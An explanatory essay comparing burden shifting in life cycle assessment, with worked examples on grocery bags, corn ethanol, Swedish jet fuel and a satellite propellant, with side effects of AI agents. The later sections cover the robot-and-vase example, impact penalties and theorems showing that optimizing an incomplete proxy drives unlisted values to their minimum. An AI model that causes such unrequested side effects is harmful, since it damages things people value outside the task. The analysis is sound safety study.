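# Burden Shifting Between Impact Categories and the Side Effects of Optimization

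## Life cycle assessment and AI side effects: the background

Life cycle assessment (LCA) is a standardized method for adding up the environmental effects of a product or system, from raw materials to disposal. It scores climate change, water use, toxicity and a dozen or so other kinds of harm separately, because a change that lowers one can raise another. Practitioners call this burden shifting. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have a related problem when they train software agents to pursue a goal. An agent may reach its goal in a way that causes side effects, which are changes to its surroundings that the task did not require and that people may not want.

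### Goal, scope and inventory

In 2006 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published the current edition of ISO 14040, which sets out the principles of LCA. The companion standard, ISO 14044, gives the detailed requirements. An assessment has four phases: goal and scope definition, inventory analysis, impact assessment and interpretation. ISO 14040 does not prescribe methods for the individual phases, so the results depend a good deal on the analyst's choices.

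A shopping bag is a simple enough product to follow through all four. *Life Cycle Assessment of grocery carrier bags* (Bisinella, Albizzati and colleagues, 2018) compared the bags sold in Danish supermarkets for the Danish Environmental Protection Agency. The agency wanted to know which bag does the least environmental harm, and how many times a shopper should reuse each of the others to match it.

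To set the scope, the analyst first chooses a functional unit, the service for which the study compares the alternatives. Comparing one cotton bag with one thin plastic bag would be unfair, since the cotton bag holds more weight and lasts longer. Bisinella and colleagues chose as their unit carrying one load of groceries, 22 litres and 12 kilograms, from a Danish supermarket to a home in 2017. Those figures match the capacity of the average low-density polyethylene (LDPE) bag, the ordinary plastic bag that every chain sold.

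The functional unit then determines how many bags of each type the job takes. The organic cotton bag in the survey held 20 litres, two litres too few, so the job took two of them, which meant 504 grams of cotton against 24 grams of plastic. Every score in an LCA is proportional to the amount of product, so rounding up to two bags doubled all of organic cotton's scores.

Scope also includes the system boundary, which defines the processes, places and times that count. The Danish study's boundary included production in Europe, packaging, transport, use and three kinds of disposal. It left out litter, which Bisinella and colleagues considered negligible in Denmark.

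In the inventory phase, the analyst goes through the processes inside the boundary one by one. As *Accounting for environmental awareness in wheat production through Life Cycle Assessment* (2026) describes, the analyst lists the inputs each process takes from nature separately from those it takes from other processes, and lists its emissions separately from the outputs that other processes use. The result is a long list of substances and quantities. Collecting the data is expensive, and the Danish team could not afford to collect much of it, so they relied mostly on public data sets and earlier bag studies.

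### From emissions to scores

An inventory is hard to interpret because it doesn't show how, for example, a gram of lead in a river compares with a gram of carbon dioxide in the air. The textbook chapter *Life Cycle Impact Assessment* (Rosenbaum, Hauschild and colleagues, 2018) opens with roughly this question, which the third phase of life cycle assessment is designed to answer.

The analyst first chooses impact categories, each covering one kind of harm and measured in its own unit. The European Commission's *Life Cycle Assessment & the EF methods* lists sixteen. Climate change is measured in kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent, acidification in moles of hydrogen ions, and land use in points from a composite of four soil properties. The analyst then assigns each substance to the categories it affects, a step called classification. A substance can belong to several categories. Sulphur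 dioxide, for example, acidifies soil and water and is also toxic to people who inhale it.

Then comes characterization. A characterization factor states how much one unit of a substance contributes to a category. The analyst multiplies every emission by its factor and adds up the products:

score for a category = sum over all substances of (characterization factor × amount)

Here is the calculation for an imaginary plastic bag, using invented emissions. One process makes plastic, and a second forms 25 grams of it into a bag. The methane factor of 30 is a round number close to those commonly used for warming over a hundred years.

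| Substance | Emitted per kg of plastic | Emitted per bag formed | Total for one bag | Climate factor (g CO₂ eq per g) | Acidification factor (mmol H⁺ eq per g) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide | 2,000 g | 10 g | 60 g | 1 | 0 |
| Methane | 10 g | 0 g | 0.25 g | 30 | 0 |
| Sulphur dioxide | 4 g | 0.02 g | 0.12 g | 0 | 1.3 |

The climate score is 60 × 1 + 0.25 × 30 = 67.5 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent, and the quarter of a gram of methane accounts for a ninth of it. The acidification score is 0.12 × 1.3 = 0.156 millimoles. The two scores have different units and can't be added, so an LCA produces a list of scores. Turning the list into a single number requires normalization and weighting, which are optional under the ISO standards and involve judgements of importance.

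LCA software does the same sum with matrices. Schnidrig, Souttre and colleagues (2023), in *Between Green Hills and Green Bills*, a study of the Swiss energy system, use the standard form, which without their adjustment for double counting is:

h = C B A⁻¹ f

It reads most easily from right to left.

- f is the final demand, the products that the functional unit calls for. For the imaginary bag it is no loose plastic and one bag, or (0, 1).
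- A is the technology matrix. Each column is a process and each row a product, with outputs positive and inputs negative. Running the plastic process once yields a kilogram of plastic, so its column is (1, 0). Forming a bag uses up 0.025 kilograms of plastic and yields one bag, so its column is (−0.025, 1).
- A⁻¹, the inverse of A, converts the demand into the number of times each process must run. Here A⁻¹ f is (0.025, 1): a fortieth of a run of plastic-making and one run of bag-forming.
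- B holds the emissions and resource use of each process per run, so B A⁻¹ f is the inventory, the "total for one bag" column in the table.
- C holds the characterization factors, with one row for each impact category.
- h is the list of scores.

The inverse is unnecessary for two processes, but it becomes useful when processes supply one another in loops, as when steelworks use electricity and power stations contain steel. Solving for all the processes at once accounts for every loop.

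The form also has limits. It is linear, so a million bags score exactly a million times as much as one, and it does not represent time or place. Gohil, Haque and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Spatio-Temporal Resolution of Process-Based Life Cycle Analysis*, show that the conventional calculation is a special case of a more general systems model that can also represent storage, change over time and the location of each process. An inventory sums emissions from different places and years, and the factors contain no information about what else the people or animals at a given site are exposed to. Rosenbaum and colleagues therefore conclude that the scores describe potential impacts and do not predict actual damage.

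### Midpoints and endpoints

A characterization factor comes from a model of a causal chain. A factory releases a substance, which spreads through air, water or soil. People, animals or plants come into contact with it, and some fall ill or die. The last step is to judge how severe that damage is. The modeller has to decide where along this chain to measure.

Midpoint indicators measure effects partway along the causal chain. The carbon dioxide equivalents above, for example, compare the warming effect of gases but not the droughts or deaths that result. Endpoint indicators measure damage at the end of the chain, to what Rosenbaum and colleagues call areas of protection: human health, the natural environment and natural resources. The Swiss energy study measures damage to human health in disability-adjusted life years, a measure of healthy life lost, and damage to ecosystems as the share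 of species that may disappear from an area over a period of time.

One midpoint can contribute to several endpoints. Climate change, for example, has a single midpoint indicator but affects both human health and the natural environment. Endpoint scores within one area share a unit, so an analyst can add them without first normalizing and weighting.

Choosing between midpoints and endpoints is a compromise, because midpoints are easier to check against measurements, while endpoints are closer to what people care about. Rosenbaum and colleagues argue that an analyst who uses a midpoint still relies on a link between the indicator and the real concern, but assumes that link instead of modelling it. They therefore reject the common view that endpoints are simply more uncertain.

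Neither kind of indicator captures a harm that has no category. Under ISO 14044, a study's categories should cover every environmental issue that the product may affect. Rosenbaum and colleagues conclude that a sustainability study cannot rely on a carbon footprint alone, because a single indicator would hide burden shifting. In practice, analysts mostly use whatever categories their software offers. Noise, for example, appears in at most one or two impact assessment methods.

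### Interpretation

The last phase is the reading of the scores, and the bag study shows why it deserves a phase of its own. For each category Bisinella and colleagues calculated how often a shopper must reuse a bag before it matches the LDPE bag:

reuses = (score of the bag − score of the LDPE bag) ÷ score of the LDPE bag

A bag with 53 times the climate score of the plastic one must therefore be reused 52 times, which is the figure for conventional cotton. Unbleached paper needs no reuse on climate alone. Across all fifteen indicators, paper needs 43 reuses and conventional cotton 7,100.

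That last number is fragile. The "all indicators" column uses the worst category for each bag, and for cotton that is ozone depletion, by a wide margin, because of the data set for cotton production. Without ozone depletion, the highest figure for conventional cotton is 1,400, which comes mainly from water use. An analyst could quote the study correctly and call paper as good as plastic by reporting only the climate column, or call cotton hopeless by reporting only the "all indicators" column.

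Interpretation also includes testing the assumptions. Bisinella and colleagues varied the rule for rounding up the number of bags and found that the result for organic cotton depended heavily on it. Consultants from COWI reviewed the finished work, but ISO requires a panel of experts throughout a study of this kind. The Danish report had no such panel, so it does not strictly comply with the standard.

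### The agent and the vase

In AI research, an agent is a program that observes the state of its surroundings and chooses actions according to a rule called its policy. In reinforcement learning, the designer supplies a reward, a number for each state or action, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. The designer never writes the policy directly, so they have to convey everything they want through the reward.

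In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) illustrated side effects with an example that later work has kept using. A robot has to move a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. If the designer rewards only moving the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over, because the straight path is shorter. This can happen without any malfunction because a reward that covers one aspect of a large environment, they wrote, "may implicitly express indifference over other aspects of the environment". If it does, even a tiny gain on the task outweighs a major disruption elsewhere.

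On the podcast AXRP in 2021, Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at DeepMind, defined a side effect as an impact an agent has on its environment that is unnecessary for achieving its objective.

A penalty for breaking the vase would protect only the vase. The room also has walls, electrical sockets and people in it, and the designer would have to think of each one. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments for agents, includes one for this problem, on the grounds that writing out every constraint is laborious and brittle. Amodei and colleagues proposed a more general approach, which is to penalize change itself. They thought this could work for two reasons. Knocking over furniture is bad in almost any task, so one measure might serve many robots. And people have already arranged their surroundings more or less to their liking, so a random change is more likely to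 hurt than to help.

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, put most of the later proposals into one formula. Slightly simplified, it is:

R(s) = R_spec(s) − λ · d(s, b)

R_spec is the reward the designer specified for the task, and s is the state the agent has brought about. The baseline b is the state that s is compared with, often the one that would exist if the agent had done nothing. The deviation measure d turns the difference between s and b into a number, and λ (lambda) sets that number's weight. Researchers disagree about how to define b and d, and their formulas differ widely.

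A few invented numbers show what λ does. Delivering the box earns 10 points and every step costs 1. The straight path takes four steps and breaks the vase, for a total of 6. The detour takes six steps, for a total of 4. With no penalty the robot takes the straight path. Now let d count, at the end, one unit for each object that is not where or how it would otherwise have been. The moved box is one unit, and the broken vase is another:

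- straight path: 6 − 2λ
- detour: 4 − λ
- standing still: 0

The robot takes the detour when λ is between 2 and 4. It still breaks the vase when λ is below 2, and does nothing when λ is above 4, because moving the box is itself a change.

This example works only if d includes the vase. Suppose dragging the box along the detour scratches a wooden floor. If neither R_spec nor d includes the floor, no value of λ will protect it. Similarly, in the LCA formula, a substance whose column in C contains only zeros has no effect on h, however much of it the processes emit. When an optimizer uses the scores to choose, such gaps can affect its choice. Schnidrig and colleagues point to energy models in which technologies without impact data appeared clean and so gained an advantage.

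Amodei and colleagues came close to the language of environmental policy when they described avoiding side effects as a proxy for avoiding negative externalities, the economist's term for harm to bystanders. But work that brings LCA and AI together, such as *Unraveling the Hidden Environmental Impacts of AI Solutions for Environment* (2021), concerns the footprint of AI systems. No published comparison of burden shifting with agents' side effects has come to light, so the one drawn here rests on two separate literatures. Both concern an optimizer that pushes hard on a goal while a measure of harm holds it back, and what happens to the things that neither the goal nor the measure covers.

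## What burden shifting is and what it is not

Life cycle assessment exists partly to catch burden shifting, yet its practitioners define the term differently. *Environmental management* (2023), a draft national standard from the Bahamas Bureau of Standards & Quality with the same text as ISO 14040, states that an analyst who considers the whole life cycle can identify burdens that shift "between life cycle stages or individual processes". Practitioners usually also count shifts from one kind of harm to another, which the passage does not mention. The European Space Agency (ESA) uses the term only where reducing impacts at one stage causes larger increases elsewhere. *Rethinking the sustainability of transitions* (Lai and Karakaya, 2024), a study of aviation fuel in Sweden, describes burden shifting as neither fully theorized nor well defined, and uses the working definition "new problem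 creation by an intended sustainability transition".

A definition that an analyst can check against numbers has to be narrower. Burden shifting occurs when an intervention, compared with a stated alternative that delivers the same functional unit, lowers at least one score and raises at least one other. If h(new) and h(old) are the two lists of scores, the test looks at the difference:

Δ = h(new) − h(old)

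The intervention shifts a burden if Δ has at least one negative entry and at least one positive entry. If every entry is positive, the new product is worse in every category, which is not burden shifting.

An analyst can also split a category's score by life stage, region, period or group of people, and apply the same test to the parts. Suppose a redesign cuts a product's climate score from 10 to 6 in manufacture but raises it from 2 to 3 in disposal. The total falls from 12 to 9, so a list of totals shows only an improvement, although disposal does more harm than before.

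Whether a substitution shifts a burden depends on what it is compared with. Lai and Karakaya give a common example, the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) to protect the ozone layer. Industry replaced them with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which are potent greenhouse gases, so the treaty is often said to have moved the problem from ozone to climate. But CFC-12, once the usual refrigerant in fridges and cars, warms the climate several times as much per kilogram as HFC-134a, its usual replacement, so the switch lowered both the ozone and climate scores. Air conditioners are a better example, because an HFC blend with a slightly higher warming factor replaced HCFC-22, a milder ozone-depleting gas.

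### Where the burden can go

Five kinds of shift are worth separating, because an assessment can detect one and miss another.

- Between categories. Ethanol from crops and ethanol from fossil feedstock are the same chemical, which makes for an unusually clean comparison. ESU-services' *Environmental impacts of ethanol depend on the biomass feedstocks used* favours crops on greenhouse gases, and fossil feedstock when other impacts count too, especially those related to land use.
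- Between life stages. In the early 2000s biofuels looked climate-neutral for road transport. Lai and Karakaya recount how later assessments found that emissions from clearing land, making the fuel and transporting it outweighed the savings at the tailpipe.
- Between regions. Jacobson, in *Effects of Ethanol (E85) versus Gasoline Vehicles on Cancer and Mortality*, modelled a switch of American vehicles from gasoline to E85, a fuel that is mostly ethanol. Ozone pollution rose in Los Angeles and the northeast and fell in the southeast.
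- Between periods. Copper mining leaves behind tailings, a waste from which metals leach into water. Lai and Karakaya warn that harms from the supply chains of new aviation fuels could persist for hundreds of thousands of years, while the climate benefit goes towards targets for the next few decades.
- Between groups of people. Growing more corn and making more ethanol adds to the health burden of people in the American Midwest, according to *Indicators of Human Health Impacts from Ethanol and Gasoline Lifecycle Air Emissions*, and relieves people along the Gulf of Mexico of some of the pollution from petroleum.

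Researchers in environmental governance tend to say "problem shifting", and they also study shifts between economic sectors. *The potential negative impact of the UNFCCC* (Adipudi, Kim and Biermann, 2025) examines climate policies in 25 industrialized countries for sectoral, geographical and temporal shifts. Earth System Governance's *ESG Data Directory* (2025) lists a repository of 117 cases in which a policy or decision meant to solve one environmental problem created another.

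A single change can involve most of these kinds at once, as in the Swedish study. Since 2021, Sweden has required suppliers to blend alternative fuels into jet fuel, with a target of 30 per cent by volume in 2030. Lai and Karakaya compared one megajoule of fossil jet fuel with one megajoule of each of two substitutes, as Swedish plants might produce them in 2030. The first uses forest residues. The second combines carbon dioxide from biological sources with hydrogen made with power from dedicated wind turbines.

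The wind-based and residue-based fuels both had lower impacts than fossil fuel in nine categories, including climate change. The wind-based fuel had the highest impacts of any fuel in six others, including freshwater ecotoxicity, human toxicity and mineral depletion. Most of this came from the turbines, which contain a lot of copper, and much of the world's copper comes from countries such as Chile, Peru and Zambia. The residue-based fuel did much worse than fossil fuel on agricultural land, water and ionizing radiation.

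The radiation, a surprising result for a fuel made of wood, follows from an assumption about electricity. Swedish heat and power plants already burn forest residues. Lai and Karakaya assumed that if aviation took some of that supply, the national grid, which is partly nuclear, would make up the lost electricity. The burden therefore moves from the atmosphere to uranium miners and people who live near the mines, through two industries outside aviation. If something else replaced the lost electricity, the burden would fall elsewhere. The study takes the mines' locations from a general database, so it shows where harm could occur but does not trace actual shipments.

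### Gasoline and corn ethanol

For years, supporters of American ethanol policy and many of its critics argued over the same two measures, energy and greenhouse gases. Mary Ann Curran of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) observed that most biofuel assessments covered only these two and fairly consistently found a net gain from ethanol. Curran warned that a policy based on them alone would probably shift burdens to other categories. The US Department of Energy still estimates that corn ethanol reduces life cycle greenhouse gas emissions by an average of 40 per cent.

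Yang, Bae and colleagues (2012), in *Replacing Gasoline with Corn Ethanol Results in Significant Environmental Problem-Shifting*, widened the comparison to 12 impacts and separated the 19 states where the corn grew, since farms differ in how much fertilizer and irrigation they need. Across the 12 impacts, E85 did not outperform gasoline. Most of the difference came from eutrophication and water scarcity. In eutrophication, nutrients from fertilizer run off into water and feed algae, which leave too little oxygen for fish. Corn contributes to water scarcity because it needs intensive irrigation in some states.

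To get a single verdict, Yang and colleagues applied weights from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency.

| E85's weighted impact compared with gasoline's | Lowest state | Average | Highest state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without indirect land-use change | 6% higher | 23% higher | 108% higher |
| With greenhouse gases from indirect land-use change | 16% higher | 33% higher | 118% higher |

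E85 came out worse even in the most favourable state. The second row, which adds emissions from land that farmers elsewhere clear to replace the corn used for fuel, is ten points higher in every column. The gap between the best and worst states is 102 points. Under these weights, where the corn grew mattered about ten times as much as whether the analyst counted the cleared land, the issue that dominated the public argument about ethanol.

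The 23 per cent is less certain than the shift itself. Before weighting the scores, an analyst has to normalize them by dividing each by a reference total, usually that of a whole country. In *The Importance of Normalization References in Interpreting Life Cycle Assessment Results* (2013), the same four researchers, Kim, Yang and colleagues, found large gaps in the only published American totals, which left out, for example, the nitrogen and phosphorus that run off into water. Filling the gaps made the eutrophication total much larger, which lowered the normalized scores in the category where ethanol looked worst. Kim and colleagues tested the old and new totals on gasoline and corn ethanol and concluded that the choice plays a decisive role. The finding that ethanol adds to eutrophication doesn't depend on this choice, because it is visible before the scores are normalized.

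Location also matters when farmers replace cotton with corn, as many American farmers did when ethanol pushed up the price of corn. On average nationally, a hectare of corn uses less water and causes less freshwater ecotoxicity than a hectare of cotton, and the two are roughly level on most other impacts. But the farmers who switch are in cotton-growing states, where the land suits corn less well. Yang (2015), in *Evaluation of the environmental impacts of agricultural systems using life cycle thinking*, used figures for those states and found that the switch still relieved freshwater ecotoxicity but made most of the other regional impacts worse. Strictly speaking, this comparison stretches the definition, because a hectare of corn and a hectare of cotton do not provide the same service.

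Ethanol's climate score may not fall at all. *Environmental outcomes of the US Renewable Fuel Standard* compares the ethanol mandate that Congress passed in 2007 with the weaker 2005 version, and finds more nitrate leaching, phosphorus runoff and soil erosion under the 2007 mandate. It also concludes that emissions from converting American land to crops were large enough to cancel the climate benefit. If that is right, the mandate damaged water quality without helping the climate, so there was no trade-off between the two.

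The EPA's 2025 report to Congress reached the milder conclusion that the mandate had a "modest positive effect" on biofuel production and therefore a modest negative effect on the environment (Voegele, 2025, *EPA publishes third RFS impact report*). The two fuels could still differ greatly in their environmental effects. Yang and colleagues compared ethanol with gasoline, while the EPA compared a country that has the mandate with one that doesn't but would still have made a lot of ethanol.

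### A satellite propellant

Some green substitutions do not shift a burden. Sentinel-3B, an Earth-observation satellite, manoeuvres with hydrazine, a propellant so toxic that technicians need elaborate precautions to load it. *Space debris through the prism of the environmental performance of space systems* (Maury, Morales Serrano and colleagues, 2022) compares this design with one that uses LMP-103S, a less hazardous propellant. The functional unit is a 12.5-year mission followed by the satellite's descent from orbit.

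LMP-103S is denser than hydrazine, so the same tanks hold 165 kilograms of it instead of 120. After the mission, the hydrazine design would have 17 kilograms left over, too little for a quick descent, so the satellite would stay in orbit for about another 89 years. The redesigned satellite could come down within 25 years. To count this benefit, Maury and colleagues added a category for space debris, which combines the risk of a collision, the number of fragments it would create and the time they would stay in orbit. The hydrazine design scored 2.3 times as high as the redesign. Its estimated probability of a collision was 27.4 per cent, against 10.5 per cent for the redesign.

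The study found no significant burden shifting in climate change, toxicity or the depletion of fossil and mineral resources. Manufacturing the propellant did more harm than before because the satellite carried more of it, but easier handling shortened the energy-intensive launch preparations in clean rooms, roughly offsetting the increase. A burden did move between life stages, from launch preparation to propellant manufacture, but it didn't significantly raise any category's total.

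Maury and colleagues' finding of no shift rests on an incomplete comparison. They left out the launcher, which makes up about 99 per cent of a complete mission's mass, and with it ozone depletion, which launches dominate. Both designs need the same launcher, however, so its impacts largely cancel out. They also had no model of emissions during re-entry, but both satellites eventually burn up, so this omission mostly concerns when they do so. The treatment of hardware is a more serious gap. The comparison assumes that the propulsion system stays about the same, although Maury and colleagues acknowledge that LMP-103S might need new thrusters and an extra pressurization module. They also published only relative scores, for reasons of confidentiality, and gave no threshold for "significant".

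### Related ideas

Burden shifting describes the effect of one change, whereas a trade-off depends on which options are available, though people often use the terms as synonyms. Say that product A has impact scores of 10 for climate and 2 for water, and product B has scores of 6 and 5. Replacing A with B shifts a burden from climate to water. If a product C scores 5 and 2, that shift was avoidable, because C is better than B on both counts, better than A on climate, and equal to A on water. There is a trade-off only if no such product exists.

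The rebound effect concerns how much people consume. If a more efficient car costs less to run, its owner may drive further. A car that emits 10 per cent less per kilometre but covers 15 per cent more kilometres emits 3.5 per cent more in total. If every score per kilometre has improved, there is no burden shifting, and a comparison that holds the functional unit constant will not show this increase.

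Regrettable substitution, which means replacing a harmful substance with another that turns out to be harmful too, is closer to burden shifting and is one common way it happens. American fuel makers added methyl tertiary butyl ether (MTBE) to gasoline to make it burn more completely. According to EWG (2012), an environmental campaign group, MTBE then leaked from underground tanks into groundwater, many states banned it, and blenders switched to ethanol. Yang and colleagues later measured the results of that switch. But a substitute that causes the same harm to the same degree is regrettable without shifting any burden. Burdens can also shift without any substitution, for instance when a factory moves.

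Unlike burden shifting, an externality doesn't require any change. A factory that has polluted a river at the same rate for fifty years harms bystanders without shifting a burden. A company that saves on electricity but pays more for its own waste disposal may shift a burden without imposing it on anyone else. Carbon leakage, in which a polluting plant moves to a country with laxer climate rules, is both an externality and a case of burden shifting.

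Burden shifting differs from Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Goodhart's law applies when a regulator counts only tailpipe emissions and rewards ethanol whose production releases as much carbon as it saves, so that the indicator improves but the climate doesn't. Burden shifting can occur even when the regulator measures the climate effect correctly and rewards ethanol that really lowers it, because the fuel may still lead to more algae in rivers. A better climate indicator would not prevent this.

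### Hard cases

Suppose new cornfields raise the nitrate in a river, but the level stays well below the point at which algae take over. The definition still counts this as burden shifting, because each kilogram of nitrate adds the same amount to the eutrophication score whatever the state of the river. This is defensible because a safe limit applies to the whole river, while an assessment usually covers one product, so a thousand farms can each look harmless but together exceed the limit. Lai and Karakaya cite legal scholars who would use planetary boundaries, a set of proposed safe limits for the whole Earth, as a common reference point for treaties that affect one another. Such limits help to decide whether a shift is acceptable, but a shift that stays within them is still burden shifting.

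ESA's definition requires the increases elsewhere to be larger than the reduction, so it would exclude a change that lowers total harm. This is easy to apply within one category. The redesign whose climate score fell from 12 to 9 would not count as burden shifting, even though disposal got worse. Between categories, "larger" has no meaning until someone decides how many kilograms of carbon dioxide are equivalent to one dead fish. Comparisons between categories therefore depend on a value judgement, and two analysts with identical scores could disagree about whether any shift had happened. The definition also ignores who bears the increase, although cleaner air on the Gulf coast does not help the Midwesterners who breathe more pollution.

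The broader definition can cover too much to be useful, because with sixteen categories, almost any change to a real product will raise some score slightly. Analysts therefore need a threshold for how large an increase counts, ideally one that reflects the uncertainty in the data. They also need to check for shifts within categories. According to the US Department of Energy, E85 reduces emissions of benzene, a known carcinogen, but increases those of acetaldehyde, a suspected one. A single score for human toxicity adds the two together and may hardly change.

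Finally, decision-makers sometimes know about the other harm and accept it. Many definitions require the harm to be unintended, though Lai and Karakaya allow that it may, rarely, be intended. If burden shifting had to be unintended, ethanol's effect on rivers would have counted until officials read the research and then stopped counting, even though the same fertilizer was still reaching the water. What officials knew matters a great deal for blame, as does whether people living by those rivers had any say.

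## Why optimizing a partial list of goals harms what is left off it

Burdens can shift without anyone intending it, and a small mathematical model helps explain why. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) asked when a machine that pursues an incomplete list of goals leaves people worse off than before. Their model was meant for AI agents, but it would apply just as well to a fuel policy that counts only greenhouse gases.

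### The model

A person wants to improve the world and has a robot to do the work. The state of the world, s, is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute the person cares about. More of an attribute is always better, so an impact category has to be turned round to fit, with clean water in place of water pollution. The model has four other parts:

- The utility function U(s) is the value of a state to the person. It is continuous and rises with every attribute.
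- The constraint C(s) ≤ 0 picks out the states that the available resources allow. C is also continuous and rises with every attribute, so more of anything uses up resources.
- Each attribute has a lower bound, a floor below which it cannot fall.
- The proxy objective is the function that the robot maximizes. It depends on fewer than L attributes and rises with each of them. The remaining attributes are unlisted.

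Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the robot eventually raises the proxy objective as far as the constraint allows, but they assume almost nothing about the route it takes, since a designer usually can't predict that.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a service that recommends content. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the designer's utility is the sum of the four. Users have limited attention, so the model caps the sum of the squares of the four values at 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being extremely hard, so the designer lists only revenue and engagement as goals. As the system optimizes these two, utility rises at first, levels off and then falls quickly. The same thing happened with every other pair of attributes they tried. If each attribute can fall to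 zero but no lower, optimizing two of them eventually gives about 7.1 of each and none of the others, a total of 14.1. An even split would give 5 of each of the four, a total of 20.

### Where the unlisted attributes end up

By Theorem 1, if the robot's changes settle into a final state, every unlisted attribute is at its floor in that state. To prove this, suppose the robot has settled on a state where clean water, an unlisted attribute, is still above its floor.

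1. Lower clean water slightly, keeping it above the floor. The proxy objective doesn't depend on clean water, so it stays the same.
2. C rises with every attribute, so having less clean water frees some resources.
3. C is continuous, so the freed resources are enough for at least a small increase in a listed attribute.
4. The proxy objective rises with every listed attribute. The new state therefore scores higher than the one the robot had settled on, which contradicts the assumption that it had maximized the proxy.

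The harm to unlisted attributes follows mainly from the assumption that all the attributes draw on a common pool of resources. The robot can then convert whatever remains of an unlisted attribute into more of a listed one. It can do this without ill will or deception. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026), which treats alignment as the gap between a true objective and its proxy, likewise finds that optimizing an incomplete criterion can be enough to cause failure.

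The proof also does not depend on people valuing the listed attributes. Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, a philosophical study of the same model, therefore applies the result to proxies that people choose only because they correlate with something else. Suppose a health programme rewards steps because people who walk more have tended to be healthier. If health is unlisted and competes with steps for the same resources, optimizing steps drives health to its minimum.

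Theorem 1 leaves open whether the final state is bad, since the gains might outweigh the losses. Theorem 2 gives a condition under which they don't. For every value of u, the set of states that satisfy the constraint and have a utility of at least u must be compact, which here means that it includes its boundary and doesn't extend to infinity in any direction. If this condition holds, then for any incomplete proxy and any u, however low, optimization eventually pushes utility down to u or below, provided that the floor of an unlisted attribute is low enough.

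The reasoning resembles the proof of Theorem 1. A continuous function on a compact set has a maximum, so one of the states with a utility of at least u has the highest proxy score among them. If the floor is low enough, the robot can start from that state, lower an unlisted attribute and spend the freed resources on a listed one, which raises the proxy score. The new state scores higher than every state with a utility of at least u, so its own utility must be below u. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse, that if the condition fails, a robot can maximize some incomplete proxy while utility keeps returning to a fixed level.

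In practice the condition usually amounts to diminishing returns. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of an attribute as

sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) ÷ (∂C/∂sᵢ)

An attribute's sensitivity is roughly the utility gained when the robot uses one more unit of resources on it. If every attribute's sensitivity falls towards zero as the attribute grows, the set is compact, given two technical conditions on the form of U and C. A robot that keeps increasing the same listed attributes gains less and less from each unit of resources, while the things it gives up become more valuable.

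### Two starting points

Neth illustrates the theorems with two attributes, happiness (x) and beauty (y). Utility is x + y, neither attribute can fall below zero, and the constraint is

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

Each extra unit of happiness takes twice as much to produce as the one before. The best state has about 3.32 units each of happiness and beauty, for a utility of 6.64. But beauty is hard to measure, so the robot maximizes only happiness.

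Suppose the world starts with 3 of each. That uses only 16 of the 20 units of resources. If the robot spends the spare ones first, its progress looks like this:

| Stage | Happiness (x) | Beauty (y) | Utility (x + y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Spare resources used up | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| Back to the starting utility | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Proxy objective at its maximum | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

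The robot gives up two units of beauty to gain the last quarter of a unit of happiness. In the final state, the sensitivity of beauty is 19 times that of happiness, but the proxy objective depends only on happiness, so this difference does not affect what the robot does.

In Neth's example, the measure of happiness stays accurate throughout the optimization. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms by which optimizing a measure can fail. Neth's example is closest to the extremal mechanism, in which optimization pushes a system into a region where the measure and the goal no longer move together. The other three mechanisms involve noise, interference with causes, and people who game the measure, and the example does not depend on any of them.

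Now suppose the world starts with 2 of each, for a utility of 4. The robot ends in the same corner, with a utility of 4.25. That is slightly better than at the start, but stopping at x = 4 and y = 2 would have given a utility of 6.

Neth uses this second starting point to argue that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's compactness condition is too weak. The condition holds in the example because it depends only on U and C, but the robot does no harm overall. Theorem 2 guarantees a loss only if the floor is low enough, and here the floor stops beauty from falling far enough to outweigh the gain. We therefore can't determine from the condition whether optimization will leave a particular world worse off.

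The condition is also too strong, because it excludes any utility function with a lower limit. Suppose utility can never fall below zero. Then for u = 0, the set in Theorem 2 contains every state that the resources allow. That set isn't compact, because the floors on the attributes don't count when compactness is assessed, and an attribute can always fall further without breaking the constraint. Neth squeezes x + y into the range between 0 and 1 with an S-shaped function that leaves the ranking of states unchanged. The robot still ends in the same corner, far from the best state, but the condition now fails. It seems odd that a lower limit on utility should stop the theorem from covering the problem.

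### Minimal Balance and Actual Balance

Neth proposes two replacements. One of them, Minimal Balance, requires that in every state with the highest possible utility, at least one unlisted attribute is above its floor. By Theorem 1, the robot puts all the unlisted attributes at their floors, so it cannot end in one of the best states. Minimal Balance can fail, though it seems modest. Neth gives a case in which one attribute takes so many resources that the best state has as little of it as possible, so a robot that ignored the attribute would do the right thing.

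Minimal Balance sets a demanding standard by comparing the outcome with a perfect world, whereas Actual Balance compares it with the present one. Actual Balance requires that some unlisted attribute is above its floor now, and that every possible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the present. Together with Theorem 1, this implies that the robot eventually makes things worse than they were. In the example, the highest utility available without any beauty is 4.25, so Actual Balance holds for the start at (3, 3), which has a utility of 6, and fails for the start at (2, 2).

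Actual Balance is easier to apply to environmental questions than compactness because it requires only an ordering of states. An official who promotes ethanol would only have to judge that no available climate gain would make up for the worst possible river pollution. People who disagree about the exact weights might still agree on that.

Neth also defines two measures of loss. Ideal proxy loss is the true utility of the best state minus that of the state the robot reaches, here 6.64 − 4.25, or about 2.4. This is the most utility it would be worth giving up to learn the true utility function and optimize that instead. Actual proxy loss is the true utility of the starting state minus that of the final state, which is 1.75 from (3, 3) and −0.25 from (2, 2).

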